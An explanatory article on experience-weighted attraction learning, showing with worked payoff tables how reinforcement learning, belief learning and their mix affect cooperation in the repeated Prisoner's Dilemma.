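# Experience-weighted attraction learning: how belief learning and reinforcement learning are mixed, and what the mix does to cooperation

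## Learning in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Experience-weighted attraction (EWA) learning is a mathematical model of how people change their behaviour as they repeat a game. It combines two older accounts of learning, reinforcement learning and belief learning. In reinforcement learning, a player becomes more or less likely to repeat an action depending on the payoff it brought. In belief learning, a player forms beliefs about what others will do from their past actions, and favours the action with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho (1997), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, presented both accounts as special cases of one rule.

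Belief learning and reinforcement learning can lead to very different behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a situation in which each person gains by being selfish but everyone is worse off if all are selfish. Mixing the two therefore affects whether cooperation survives.

### The game and its payoffs

Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each receives the reward R. If both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator the sucker's payoff S. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S.

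In a single round, defecting pays more than cooperating whatever the other player does. It pays T rather than R if the other player cooperates, and P rather than S if the other player defects. A best response is an action with the highest payoff, given what the others do or what a player believes they will do. Defection is the best response to either choice, so it strictly dominates cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that a player needs to know only their own payoffs to reach this conclusion, and nothing about the other's payoffs or rationality. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Yet both players would earn more from mutual cooperation, since R is greater than P.

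Two sets of payoffs recur below. The first, which Robert Axelrod's 1984 book on the game made common, is easy to calculate with by hand. The second comes from *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (Cimini and Sánchez, 2014), which simulated 1,000 players on a network, each playing against several neighbours at once.

| Use | T | R | P | S | Gain from defecting on a cooperator (T − R) | Gain from defecting on a defector (P − S) |
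|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Network simulations | 3/2 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the network game a player must take the same action towards every neighbour. If a share x of the neighbours cooperate, cooperating earns Rx + S(1 − x) per neighbour and defecting earns Tx + P(1 − x). With the simulation payoffs these come to 1.5x − 0.5 and 1.5x. Defecting therefore earns half a point more per neighbour, however many of them cooperate. For example, if six of a player's ten neighbours cooperate, cooperating earns 6 × 1 + 4 × (−1/2) = 4 points and defecting earns 6 × 3/2 = 9. With the hand-calculation payoffs, defecting earns 1 + x more per neighbour, so the temptation to defect grows as more neighbours cooperate.

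Both sets also satisfy 2R > T + S, which matters only when the game repeats. It ensures that two players who always cooperate earn more than two who take turns exploiting each other. With the first set, constant cooperation earns each player 3 points a round, compared with an average of 2.5 from taking turns. With the second, it earns 1 compared with 0.5.

### Actions, strategies and learning rules

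Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation, wanted to know whether people would learn to reach what is now called a Nash equilibrium. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not settle on unconditional defection.

Much larger experiments have since produced similar results. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* draws on 161 laboratory sessions with 2,612 participants. Each participant played a series of repeated games with randomly chosen partners, and each game had a fixed chance of continuing after every round. On average, participants cooperated 44.1% of the time. The rate was 10.5% in games where the chance of continuing was too low for cooperation to be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and 53.6% in the games most favourable to cooperation.

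Equilibrium theory does not explain these numbers well. If both players know which round is the last, they have reason to defect in it, and therefore in the round before, and so on back to the first. If the game is likely enough to continue, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but so can permanent defection and many patterns in between. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder therefore use learning to predict which of these patterns people reach.

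To say what people learn, one has to keep apart three things that ordinary speech runs together. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, draw the lines clearly:

- An action is what a player does in one round: C or D.
- A strategy is a rule that gives the next action, or the probability of each action, for any history of play so far. Tit for tat, for instance, cooperates in the opening round and afterwards copies the other player's previous action.
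- A learning rule changes the player's behaviour in the light of experience. It may replace one strategy with another, or shift the probabilities inside a strategy.

A player can thus switch from cooperating to defecting without having learned anything. A tit-for-tat player defects after the partner defects, but the strategy doesn't change. Learning would change the strategy, for example by making the player more willing to cooperate after a partner's defection. In the simplest models, the strategy is a single probability of cooperating, and learning raises or lowers that probability. Cimini and Sánchez use conditional strategies with several adjustable numbers, which makes it much harder to say which of them a given experience should change.

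The distinction also affects what "best response" means. Suppose two people play ten rounds with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and one of them considers only two strategies, tit for tat and always defecting. Against a partner who plays tit for tat, tit for tat earns 30 points, while always defecting earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. Against a partner who always defects, tit for tat earns 9 and always defecting earns 10. Anyone who puts the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player above 1 in 17 therefore does better with tit for tat. So a belief learner who chooses among whole strategies may well end up cooperating, while one who chooses only the next action, based on a belief about the other's next action, will defect every time. The best-response rule that Cimini and Sánchez study works round by round, comparing what cooperating and defecting would each have earned given what the neighbours did in the last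 round.

### Received and forgone payoffs

Every round gives a player one payoff and withholds another. The received payoff is what the chosen action earned. The forgone payoff is what the other action would have earned in that same round, with everyone else's actions unchanged. Say that Ann cooperates and Bob defects, with the hand-calculation payoffs. Ann receives 0, and her forgone payoff is 1, because defecting against Bob's defection would have paid P. Bob receives 5 and his forgone payoff is 3. The four possible cases look like this from one player's side:

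| Own action | Other's action | Received payoff | Forgone payoff | Forgone minus received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| C | D | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| D | C | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| D | D | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Defection is dominant in each round because it gives a higher payoff than cooperation whatever the other player does. A player who gives forgone payoffs as much weight as received ones therefore has a reason to move towards defection after every round, whichever action they chose.

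Received payoffs are more ambiguous, because a player needs a standard to judge them by. Suppose the standard is 2 points, halfway between P and R. After Ann's round with Bob, reinforcement learning makes her less inclined to cooperate, since her payoff of 0 is below the standard, and makes him more inclined to defect. Belief learning also moves both of them towards defection. With this standard, the two rules disagree only when both players have chosen the same action. After mutual cooperation, each player has received 3, which is above the standard, so reinforcement learning strengthens cooperation. Belief learning favours defection, because defecting would have earned 5. After mutual defection, each has received only 1, so reinforcement learning pushes the players away from defecting, while belief learning keeps them defecting.

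However, the forgone payoff holds the other player's action fixed in the round just played and leaves out that player's reaction in later rounds. Ann could have earned 5 points in one round by defecting on a cooperator. But if her partner plays tit for tat, the partner would have defected in the next round, and the table does not include the points Ann would have lost as a result.

### What a player has to know

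A player who learns by reinforcement has to remember what they did and what they earned. A player who learns by best response has to observe what others did and know the payoff table to work out what the untried action would have earned.

Game theorists have names for these two levels of information. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) calls a learning rule uncoupled if a player's strategy depends on their own payoff function and on the past play of all the others. Best response is one such rule. A rule is completely uncoupled, or payoff-based, if the strategy depends only on the player's own past actions and the payoffs they received. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) uses the same definition and calls this class highly restrictive in the information it allows, though some rules within it still bring players to the outcome with the highest total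 payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two levels differ less than they seem to. All four payoffs are different, so a player who knows the payoff table and has just received 0 can infer that the other defected. The same holds on the network. With ten neighbours and the simulation payoffs, a cooperator's total is 1.5n − 5 when n neighbours cooperate, so the player can work out n from the total. The remaining difference is that a payoff-based learner lacks the table or does not use it, and so has no forgone payoffs to compare.

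Neither kind of rule requires players to know what others earn. Cimini and Sánchez count this in favour of both, because people often see what others do but not what they gain, and because most of the experiments they review suggest that players of such games respond to others' cooperation and take little account of others' payoffs.

### Stationary distributions

A population can settle into a steady pattern even if no individual ever stops learning. In a hypothetical population, 1,000 players each cooperate or defect in every round. From one round to the next, 30% of the cooperators switch to defecting and 20% of the defectors switch to cooperating.

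If all 1,000 people start by cooperating, 700 cooperators remain after one round. After the second there are 550, because 490 of the 700 keep cooperating and 60 of the 300 defectors return to cooperation. The expected numbers after that are 475 and 437.5, with the distance from 400 halving each round. If everyone starts by defecting, the expected numbers of cooperators are 200, 300, 350 and 375, approaching 400 from below. At 400 the population has reached its stationary distribution. In each round about 120 cooperators switch to defection and about 120 of the 600 defectors switch to cooperation, so the totals hold steady even though about 240 people change their choice.

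If defectors instead never return to cooperation, the number of cooperators falls from 1,000 to 700, 490, 343 and on towards zero. Universal defection is also a stationary distribution, because a population that reaches it stays there. So the existence of a stationary distribution does not show that cooperation lasts, which depends on the share of cooperators in that distribution.

The same idea applies to strategies. If each player's strategy contains an adjustable probability of cooperating, we can plot how many players have a value near 0, near 0.1 and so on up to 1. The strategy parameters have a stationary distribution when the shape of that plot stops changing, even if individual players' values keep changing.

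Such a distribution does not always exist. Cimini and Sánchez also simulated players who learn by copying a neighbour's strategy. In general, only one strategy survived in each run. Unless everyone ended up defecting, the surviving strategy usually varied widely between runs, so it depended largely on chance. To explain a regularity in how people behave, a learning rule should lead to much the same spread of strategies each time.

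Players who best-respond to their beliefs in each round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma will defect, because defection is the best response to any belief about the others' next actions, even an accurate one. Reinforcement learning leaves room for cooperation, since mutual cooperation can satisfy both players and mutual defection can disappoint them. If people learn in both ways at once, how much of each is compatible with lasting cooperation depends partly on whether cooperation declines gradually as the weight on forgone payoffs increases, or survives up to some threshold and then collapses.

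## Reinforcement learning and belief learning on their own

Reinforcement learning began in animal psychology. Edward Thorndike concluded from experiments in the 1890s that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response that brought satisfaction and less likely to repeat one that brought discomfort. The stronger the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change. He called this the Law of Effect. Researchers later turned the idea into formulas for games, and the two best known differ in whether a poor payoff can count against an action.

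### Adding up payoffs

Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed a very simple rule in 1995. A player holds an attraction, a running score, for each action. After every round the player adds the payoff received to the attraction of the action just played, and leaves the other attraction alone:

new attraction of the action played = old attraction + payoff received

probability of cooperating = attraction of C / (attraction of C + attraction of D)

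Suppose both attractions start at 10, so the player cooperates half the time, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. After mutual cooperation, the probability of cooperating rises to 13/23, or 57%. If the player defects and the partner cooperates, it falls to 10/25, or 40%. After mutual defection, it falls slightly to 10/21, or 48%. If the player cooperates and the partner defects, the payoff is 0 and nothing changes. The attractions have to stay positive, so if payoffs can be negative, one first adds a constant to every payoff.

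Learning slows as the attractions grow. With 1,000 points on each action instead of 10, the same round of mutual cooperation would raise the probability of cooperating by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma this rule drifts towards defection, even though the player never compares the two actions. Against a partner who cooperates half the time, cooperating earns 1.5 points on average and defecting earns 3, so defection gains twice as much attraction, on average, each time the player tries it. Defecting also earns more on average against any other partner whose behaviour does not depend on the player's. Mutual defection leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation would, but it still adds a point to defection's attraction, because the rule has no way to count a payoff of 1 against the action that earned it.

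### Judging payoffs against an aspiration

An older model, which Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published in 1955, allows for disappointment. In the version that sociologists adapted for games, each player has an aspiration level A, the payoff they regard as satisfactory. A payoff above A makes the player more likely to repeat the action, and a payoff below A makes them less likely to. The stimulus s measures how satisfying or disappointing the payoff was:

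s = (payoff received − A) / (largest possible distance between a payoff and A)

It always lies between −1 and 1. The learning rate ℓ, between 0 and 1, sets how far a given stimulus moves the player.

Michael Macy and Andreas Flache studied this model in 2002 with the payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and an aspiration level of 2. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated their work and explained some puzzling results. With these numbers no payoff is more than 2 points from the aspiration level, so the stimulus is the payoff minus 2, divided by 2. If y is the probability that a player cooperates, the four cases are:

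| Own action | Other's action | Payoff | Stimulus s | New probability of cooperating | Starting from y = 0.5, with ℓ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 3 | +1/2 | y + (1 − y)ℓs | 0.625 |
| C | D | 0 | −1 | y + yℓs | 0.25 |
| D | C | 4 | +1 | y − yℓs | 0.25 |
| D | D | 1 | −1/2 | y − (1 − y)ℓs | 0.625 |

The factors y and 1 − y keep the probability between 0 and 1. A player who already cooperates 90% of the time has 10 percentage points left to gain, and each satisfying round of cooperation closes a fraction of the remaining gap.

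Unlike Roth and Erev's rule, this one moves both players towards cooperation after mutual defection. At y = 0.5, the push is as strong as it is after mutual cooperation.

### Where the average change is zero

What happens to two such players over time? One way to find out is to look for a probability at which the pushes in the two directions balance. Suppose both players cooperate with the same probability y. Both cooperate with probability y², and both defect with probability (1 − y)². A given player is the only cooperator with probability y(1 − y), and the only defector with the same probability. Multiplying each case's probability by its change in y and adding up gives

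expected change = ℓ × [ y²(1 − y)/2 − y²(1 − y) − y²(1 − y) + (1 − y)³/2 ]

which simplifies to

expected change = ℓ × (1 − y)/2 × [ (1 − y)² − 3y² ].

The expected change is zero at two values of y. One is y = 1, where both players always cooperate. The other is where (1 − y)² = 3y², so 1 − y = √3 × y and y = 1/(1 + √3), or about 0.37. The learning rate affects the size of the expected change but not where it is zero.

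Below 0.37 the expected change is positive, and above 0.37 it is negative, so players who stray from this point tend to move back towards it. Macy and Flache called it a self-correcting equilibrium. At this point, both players cooperate in only 13% of rounds, both defect in 40%, and one exploits the other in 46%. Their average payoff is 1.73, which is below their aspiration level of 2, so they keep changing their behaviour but on average stay near 0.37.

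Flache and Macy (2002) defined a self-correcting equilibrium as a point where the expected change is zero and both rewarding and punishing outcomes remain possible. Izquierdo and colleagues add that the point must be stable, because in some games players pushed slightly off a point of zero expected change keep moving away from it.

Mutual cooperation with probability 1 is a different kind of equilibrium, which Macy and Flache called self-reinforcing. Both players receive 3 and are satisfied, so a pair that is exactly at this point never leaves it.

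### How chance cooperation locks in

The expected change suggests that players will stay near 0.37 and never reach lasting cooperation. In simulations they often do reach it, because actual play follows one random path, which can depart from the average.

If two players each start with a probability of cooperating, y, of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5, each round of mutual cooperation closes a quarter of the gap between y and 1. As they keep cooperating, y rises to 0.63, 0.72, 0.79 and 0.84. The chance that both cooperate in each of the first five rounds is only about 2%, but the chance that they cooperate forever is still a little under 1%, because the risk of defection shrinks so quickly. For a pair that has reached 0.9, Izquierdo and colleagues put the chance of cooperating in every later round at about 44%.

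Near full cooperation, each player's probability of cooperating, y, usually rises, but its average change is negative. At y = 0.9, both players cooperate in 81% of rounds, and their probabilities then rise by 0.025. In 18% of rounds exactly one of them defects, and both probabilities fall to 0.45, which makes the average change −0.06. The players can recover after a fall, and with these payoffs and this aspiration level, some run of cooperation will eventually continue forever.

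Flache and Macy call this route to cooperation stochastic collusion. They built a general model that includes the Bush-Mosteller and Roth-Erev models as special cases and found that both can produce it.

Whether players learn to cooperate within a realistic number of rounds depends heavily on the learning rate, ℓ. With ℓ = 0.5, Izquierdo and colleagues found that almost every pair was nearly certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With ℓ = 1/16, the 1,000 simulated pairs were still clustered around a 0.37 probability of cooperating after more than two million rounds. When learning steps are small, players need a very long run of lucky rounds to escape this level, and a single defection early in the run undoes much of their progress.

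Cooperation under this rule is more fragile when players sometimes carry out the wrong action, because no run of cooperation can then last forever. When players make one mistake in a thousand rounds and ℓ = 0.5, they occasionally stop cooperating but soon start again. With ℓ = 0.25, they usually take much longer to recover.

### What the aspiration level does

An aspiration level of 2 lies between P and R, so mutual cooperation satisfies players and mutual defection does not. Moving it changes which outcomes players accept. With the same payoffs and the same formulas:

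| Aspiration level | Outcomes that satisfy a player | Outcomes that satisfy both players | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (between S and P) | T, R and P | Mutual cooperation and mutual defection | Towards defection from every y between 0 and 1 |
| 2 (between P and R) | T and R | Mutual cooperation | Towards y = 0.37 |
| 3.5 (between R and T) | T only | None | Towards y = 0.43 |

Players with low aspirations find it harder to cooperate because they are easily satisfied. With A = 0.5, they are content with a payoff of 1, so mutual defection can also become permanent. Izquierdo and colleagues started pairs at a cooperation probability of 0.9 and found that about 70% ended in permanent cooperation and 30% in permanent defection. Small mistakes then shift the outcome towards defection. A single mistaken defection is enough to move both players away from near-full cooperation, whereas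 a mistaken cooperation near full defection pays the cooperator 0 and the defector 4, which makes both more inclined to defect.

Players who want more than R cooperate fairly often, about 43% of the time, but mainly because they keep switching actions. Mutual cooperation disappoints them too, so they can't settle on it.

The differences are sharpest when players always repeat an action that satisfied them and always switch after a disappointment. Tanabe and Masuda (2011), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, compared such players with fixed aspiration levels. Those with an aspiration level between P and R play win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov. If two of them both defect, both switch to cooperation. Only the pairing of two win-stay lose-shift players produced lasting mutual cooperation. A player with an aspiration level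 between S and P stops cooperating after meeting a defector and then keeps defecting. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, compare this with a noisy form of grim, a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects and always defects afterward.

### Aspirations that adapt

People may come to expect what they usually get. A common way to model this is to move the aspiration level part of the way towards each new payoff:

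new A = (1 − h) × old A + h × payoff received

The parameter h sets how quickly aspirations adapt. If h = 0, they never change, and if h = 1, the player compares each payoff only with the previous one.

Adaptation can help or harm cooperation. Players who start out wanting too much can learn to accept R, but players who defect for a long time can get used to P and stop trying to escape. Fast adaptation creates another problem, because a player who has just earned 5 points by exploiting someone will find the 3 points from mutual cooperation disappointing in the next round.

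Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied a model in which a player switches action only after a payoff below their aspiration level, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Aspirations adapt over time and occasionally change at random. They proved that if aspirations adapt slowly enough and the random changes are rare enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time.

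Macy and Flache's version of the model gives much less cooperation when aspirations adapt. Masuda and Nakamura (2010), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, traced this to weak stimuli. They used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, set the initial aspiration level to their average, 2.25, and replaced the stimulus with tanh[β(payoff − A)], which stays between −1 and 1 and gets steeper as β increases. With β = 3, a payoff of 3 in the opening round gives a stimulus of 0.98, compared with at most 0.27 in Macy and Flache's formula. After one round of mutual cooperation, a player whose probability of cooperating started at 0.5 moves to 0.99, instead of 0.64 or less.

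With β above about 2.7 and h small, simulated pairs cooperated in a large share of rounds, even in games of only 100 rounds. This result was fairly robust to players carrying out the wrong action 10% of the time, and pairs still cooperated at moderate values of h. So cooperation is possible with adaptive aspirations, but players have to react strongly to each round while changing their expectations more gradually.

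Mistakes can even rescue players who have got used to defecting. In Tanabe and Masuda's simulations, with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, pairs who started with aspirations below P settled into mutual defection as long as nobody made a mistake. Suppose Ann and Bob have done so, their aspirations have risen to almost exactly 2, and h = 0.1. They repeat whatever satisfies them and switch after any disappointment. Then Bob cooperates by accident:

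| Round | Ann | Bob | Payoffs (Ann, Bob) | Aspirations afterwards (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C, by mistake | 5, 0 | 2.30, 1.80 |
| 2 | D | D | 2, 2 | 2.27, 1.82 |
| 3 | C | D | 0, 5 | 2.04, 2.14 |
| 4 | D | D | 2, 2 | 2.04, 2.12 |
| 5 | C | C | 4, 4 | 2.23, 2.31 |

Ann's windfall in round 1 raises her expectations, so mutual defection now disappoints her and she tries cooperating. That gives Bob a windfall too. By round 4 both want more than 2 points, so both switch and reach mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, this sequence happens only if h is below about 0.18. If aspirations adapt faster than that, Ann's aspiration falls back below 2 after her payoff of 0 in round 3.

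Reinforcement learners are still not generous. They cooperate when defecting stops earning them more points, which requires a partner who reacts to their moves. Masuda and Nakamura's players defected almost every time against partners who always cooperated, and earned more than 4.5 points a round. Against tit for tat, they cooperated in only about half the rounds and earned about 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 they could have earned by always cooperating.

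### Beliefs about the next action

The classic form of belief learning is fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown introduced in 1951. The player assumes that the partner cooperates with some fixed probability and estimates it from how often the partner has cooperated so far. In weighted fictitious play, recent rounds count for more. The player keeps one weight for the partner's cooperation and one for defection. After each round the player multiplies both by a decay factor φ, between 0 and 1, and adds 1 to the weight of whatever the partner just did. The belief that the partner will cooperate is then

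μ = weight of C / (weight of C + weight of D).

When φ = 1, every round counts equally, which gives ordinary fictitious play. When φ = 0, only the last round counts, which gives the Cournot rule, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot's nineteenth-century model of firms that respond to their rival's latest output.

Suppose a partner has played C, C, D, C and D, in that order, and the player started with no prior belief. Fictitious play gives μ = 3/5. With φ = 0.5, the rounds have weights of 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so μ is 0.6875/1.9375, or about 0.35. The Cournot rule gives μ = 0, because the partner defected in the last round.

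With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected gain from defecting is 1 + μ, so a player who always picks the better action will defect whatever μ is.

Models of real people usually allow for some randomness. In logit choice, a player is more likely to choose the better action but does not always do so:

probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + exp[λ × (expected payoff of D − expected payoff of C)])

The sensitivity λ sets how sharply choice follows payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player almost always picks the better action. The three beliefs from the example lead to these probabilities:

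| Rule | Belief μ | Expected gain from defecting | Probability of cooperating, λ = 1 | Probability of cooperating, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot | 0 | 1 | 27% | 4.7% |
| Weighted, φ = 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.35 | 21% | 1.7% |
| Fictitious play | 0.60 | 1.60 | 17% | 0.8% |

With these payoffs, the more a player expects the partner to cooperate, the less the player cooperates, because defecting gains more against a partner who cooperates. Even two logit players who correctly estimate each other's cooperation would each cooperate only about 23% of the time with λ = 1 and 4% with λ = 3, and only because their choices are partly random.

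With the payoffs in Cimini and Sánchez's network simulations, defecting always earns half a point more per neighbour than cooperating, so beliefs about what the neighbours will do don't affect the choice. A logit player with λ = 1 who chooses by the payoff per neighbour would cooperate 38% of the time, whether they expected all their neighbours to cooperate or none.

Like forgone payoffs, these calculations leave out how the partner will respond in later rounds.

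### Beliefs about the partner's strategy

A belief learner can account for a partner's later responses by forming beliefs about the partner's whole strategy. Gill and Rosokha (2022), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a game that makes this easy to calculate. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and R was 32, 40 or 48 depending on the group.

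Take R = 40, and suppose a player is choosing between tit for tat and always defecting. The expected totals over the whole game are:

| Player's strategy | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 4 × 40 = 160 | 12 + 3 × 25 = 87 | 4 × 40 = 160 |
| Always defect | 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 | 4 × 25 = 100 | 4 × 50 = 200 |

The opening round always takes place, and on average three more follow. If the partner plays tit for tat, defecting gains 10 points in the opening round but loses 15 in each later one. If the partner always defects, playing tit for tat loses 13 points in the opening round and nothing after that.

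Suppose the player thinks the partner plays tit for tat with probability m and otherwise always defects. Tit for tat is the better choice when 35m > 13(1 − m), which means m must be above 13/48, or about 27%. The threshold is only 16% with R = 48 but 81% with R = 32, even though cooperation is an equilibrium in all three versions of the game. Two belief learners with the same payoffs can therefore settle into cooperation or defection depending on what they believed at the start.

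A player who expects the partner to cooperate must also expect retaliation for defecting, or always defecting will look like the better choice. Suppose the player is sure that the partner will cooperate in the first round, but doesn't know whether the partner plays tit for tat or always cooperates. Tit for tat earns 160 either way. Always defecting earns 125 against tit for tat and 200 against an unconditional cooperator, so tit for tat is the better choice only if the player thinks the chance that the partner plays it is above 40/75, or about 53%.

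There is evidence that people form useful beliefs of this kind. Gill and Rosokha had 394 people play 25 of these games with randomly chosen partners. At the start of each game, participants picked one of ten strategies, including tit for tat, grim and always defect, and a computer played it for them. In the first and last games, they were also paid for accurately estimating how many others would choose each strategy.

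Participants' first estimates matched the actual choices quite well on average, and their estimates became more accurate with experience. Most participants chose a strategy that did well given their own beliefs, and those beliefs strongly predicted whether they cooperated. This fits belief learning about strategies much better than belief learning about single actions, under which defecting is the better choice however optimistic the player is. Gill and Rosokha point out that some people may cooperate because they want to reciprocate the cooperation they expect, so the result does not prove that people were only calculating payoffs. The design also gave participants a short list of strategies, whereas in ordinary play people have to infer a partner's strategy from what the partner does.

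People also learned differently. Participants who scored high on a survey measure of trust reacted more strongly when others cooperated, and those who scored low reacted more strongly when others did not. By the end, the more trusting participants were more optimistic and cooperated more often.

Reinforcement learning can also apply to whole strategies. Izquierdo and colleagues recount that most reinforcement models fitted to experiments had wrongly predicted that people would not learn to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Erev and Roth argued in 2001 that these models failed because they let players learn only about single actions, and that reinforcement learning could explain cooperation if players also learned about strategies such as tit for tat.

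More recently, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) simulated pairs of learning algorithms in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*. The algorithms could choose a different action after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and they valued future payoffs as well as immediate ones. When they rarely experimented, only three pairs of strategies were stable: both always defecting, both playing a version of grim, and both playing win-stay lose-shift, which is the only one of the three that reliably recovers from mistakes.

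Chance again helped. When Barfuss and Meylahn averaged out the randomness in learning, at most 40–50% of starting points led to win-stay lose-shift, whereas more than 80% of pairs reached it with the randomness left in. But the algorithms needed around a million rounds when they learned after every round, and around a hundred thousand when they learned from large batches of rounds, far more than the hundred or so that each of Gill and Rosokha's participants played.

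## How experience-weighted attraction learning joins the two

Economists long regarded reinforcement learning and belief learning as different in kind. The game theorist Reinhard Selten described the difference in 1991. In what he called rote learning, success and failure directly change how likely a player is to choose an action. In belief learning, experience strengthens or weakens a belief and affects behaviour only through that belief.

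A reinforcement learner keeps a score for each of their own actions, while a player who uses fictitious play keeps a tally of the partner's actions. In *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, Camerer and Ho showed that a belief learner could keep a score for each of their own actions instead of a tally and still make exactly the same choices.

### Replacing beliefs with payoffs

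In weighted fictitious play, beliefs come from two running weights, one for each of the partner's actions, which shrink by the factor φ each round before the latest action adds 1 to its own weight. If N(t) is the sum of the two weights after round t, then

N(t) = φ × N(t − 1) + 1.

Dividing the weights by N(t) gives the player's beliefs, so the expected payoff E of either action is

E(t) = (weight of C × payoff against C + weight of D × payoff against D) / N(t).

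Each new round changes the top line of this fraction in two ways. It multiplies everything already there by φ, and it adds the payoff that the action earns against the partner's latest move. Before the round, the top line was equal to N(t − 1) × E(t − 1). So we can also write

E(t) = [φ × N(t − 1) × E(t − 1) + payoff of the action in round t] / N(t).

The formula no longer contains the belief. It is a weighted average of the payoffs that the action earned, or would have earned, in each past round. The latest payoff is the received payoff for the action the player chose and the forgone payoff for the other action.

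We can check this with the partner from the previous section, who played C, C, D, C and D. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, φ is 0.5, and the player starts with no prior belief.

| Round | Partner's action | Belief that the partner will cooperate | Payoff of C in this round | Payoff of D in this round | N | Weighted average for C | Weighted average for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
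| 2 | C | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | D | 0.43 | 0 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.29 | 2.71 |
| 4 | C | 0.73 | 3 | 5 | 1.88 | 2.20 | 3.93 |
| 5 | D | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 1.94 | 1.06 | 2.42 |

A belief learner gets the same numbers. After round 5, they expect cooperation to earn 0.355 × 3 = 1.06 and defection to earn 0.355 × 5 + 0.645 × 1 = 2.42.

The table leaves out the player's own actions because a belief learner updates both averages in full after every round, whichever action they chose. Belief learning is a kind of reinforcement learning in which players also reinforce the actions they did not take, by the full amount those actions would have earned. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, call the beliefs an epiphenomenon, meaning that the calculation can be done without them. They credit other researchers with noticing the connection, including Yin-Wong Cheung and Daniel Friedman in 1997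 and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine in 1998.

The equivalence covers only beliefs built from weighted counts of past actions. A player who notices that the partner alternates between C and D can confidently predict the next move, but no weighted average of past payoffs captures that pattern. No such average captures a player's expectation that the partner will retaliate, either.

The payoffs also have to stay the same. Suppose a player who weights all rounds equally has faced the same five moves, so the averages are 1.8 for cooperating and 3.4 for defecting. The experimenter then cuts the temptation payoff from 5 to 2. A player who remembers that the partner cooperated 60% of the time can recalculate at once. Defecting now has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so cooperating is better, at 1.8. A player who remembers only the averages will keep defecting until new, lower payoffs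 have brought the 3.4 down.

However, as long as the payoffs don't change, researchers can't tell these two players apart by their choices alone. To find out whether people hold beliefs, they need other evidence, such as the estimates that Gill and Rosokha paid their participants to make.

### The full rule

EWA learning starts from the payoff version of belief learning and makes two parts of it adjustable. Forgone payoffs can count for less than received ones, and attractions can add up over time instead of averaging. If Q is the attraction of an action, a player updates it after each round as follows:

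Q(t) = [φ × N(t − 1) × Q(t − 1) + payoff term] / N(t)

payoff term of the action played = payoff received

payoff term of the other action = δ × forgone payoff

N(t) = (1 − κ) × φ × N(t − 1) + 1

In the next round, the player makes a logit choice, with attractions in place of expected payoffs:

probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + exp[λ × (Q of D − Q of C)])

The forgone-payoff weight δ runs from 0, where players learn only from the payoffs they received, to 1, where they treat forgone payoffs the same as received ones. Camerer and colleagues suggest that δ reflects how readily people imagine alternatives or feel regret, and how reliable their information about forgone payoffs is. In games where players can't work out the forgone payoff, researchers have to substitute an estimate, such as an average of the possible values.

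The decay φ sets how much of the old attraction carries over to the next round. Attractions may decay because people forget the past, or because they deliberately discount it when they think others are changing their behaviour. In some games φ affects whether play settles down. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2008) showed that when players give more weight to recent rounds in games where fictitious play is unstable, their average behaviour over time often converges even though their beliefs and strategies keep cycling.

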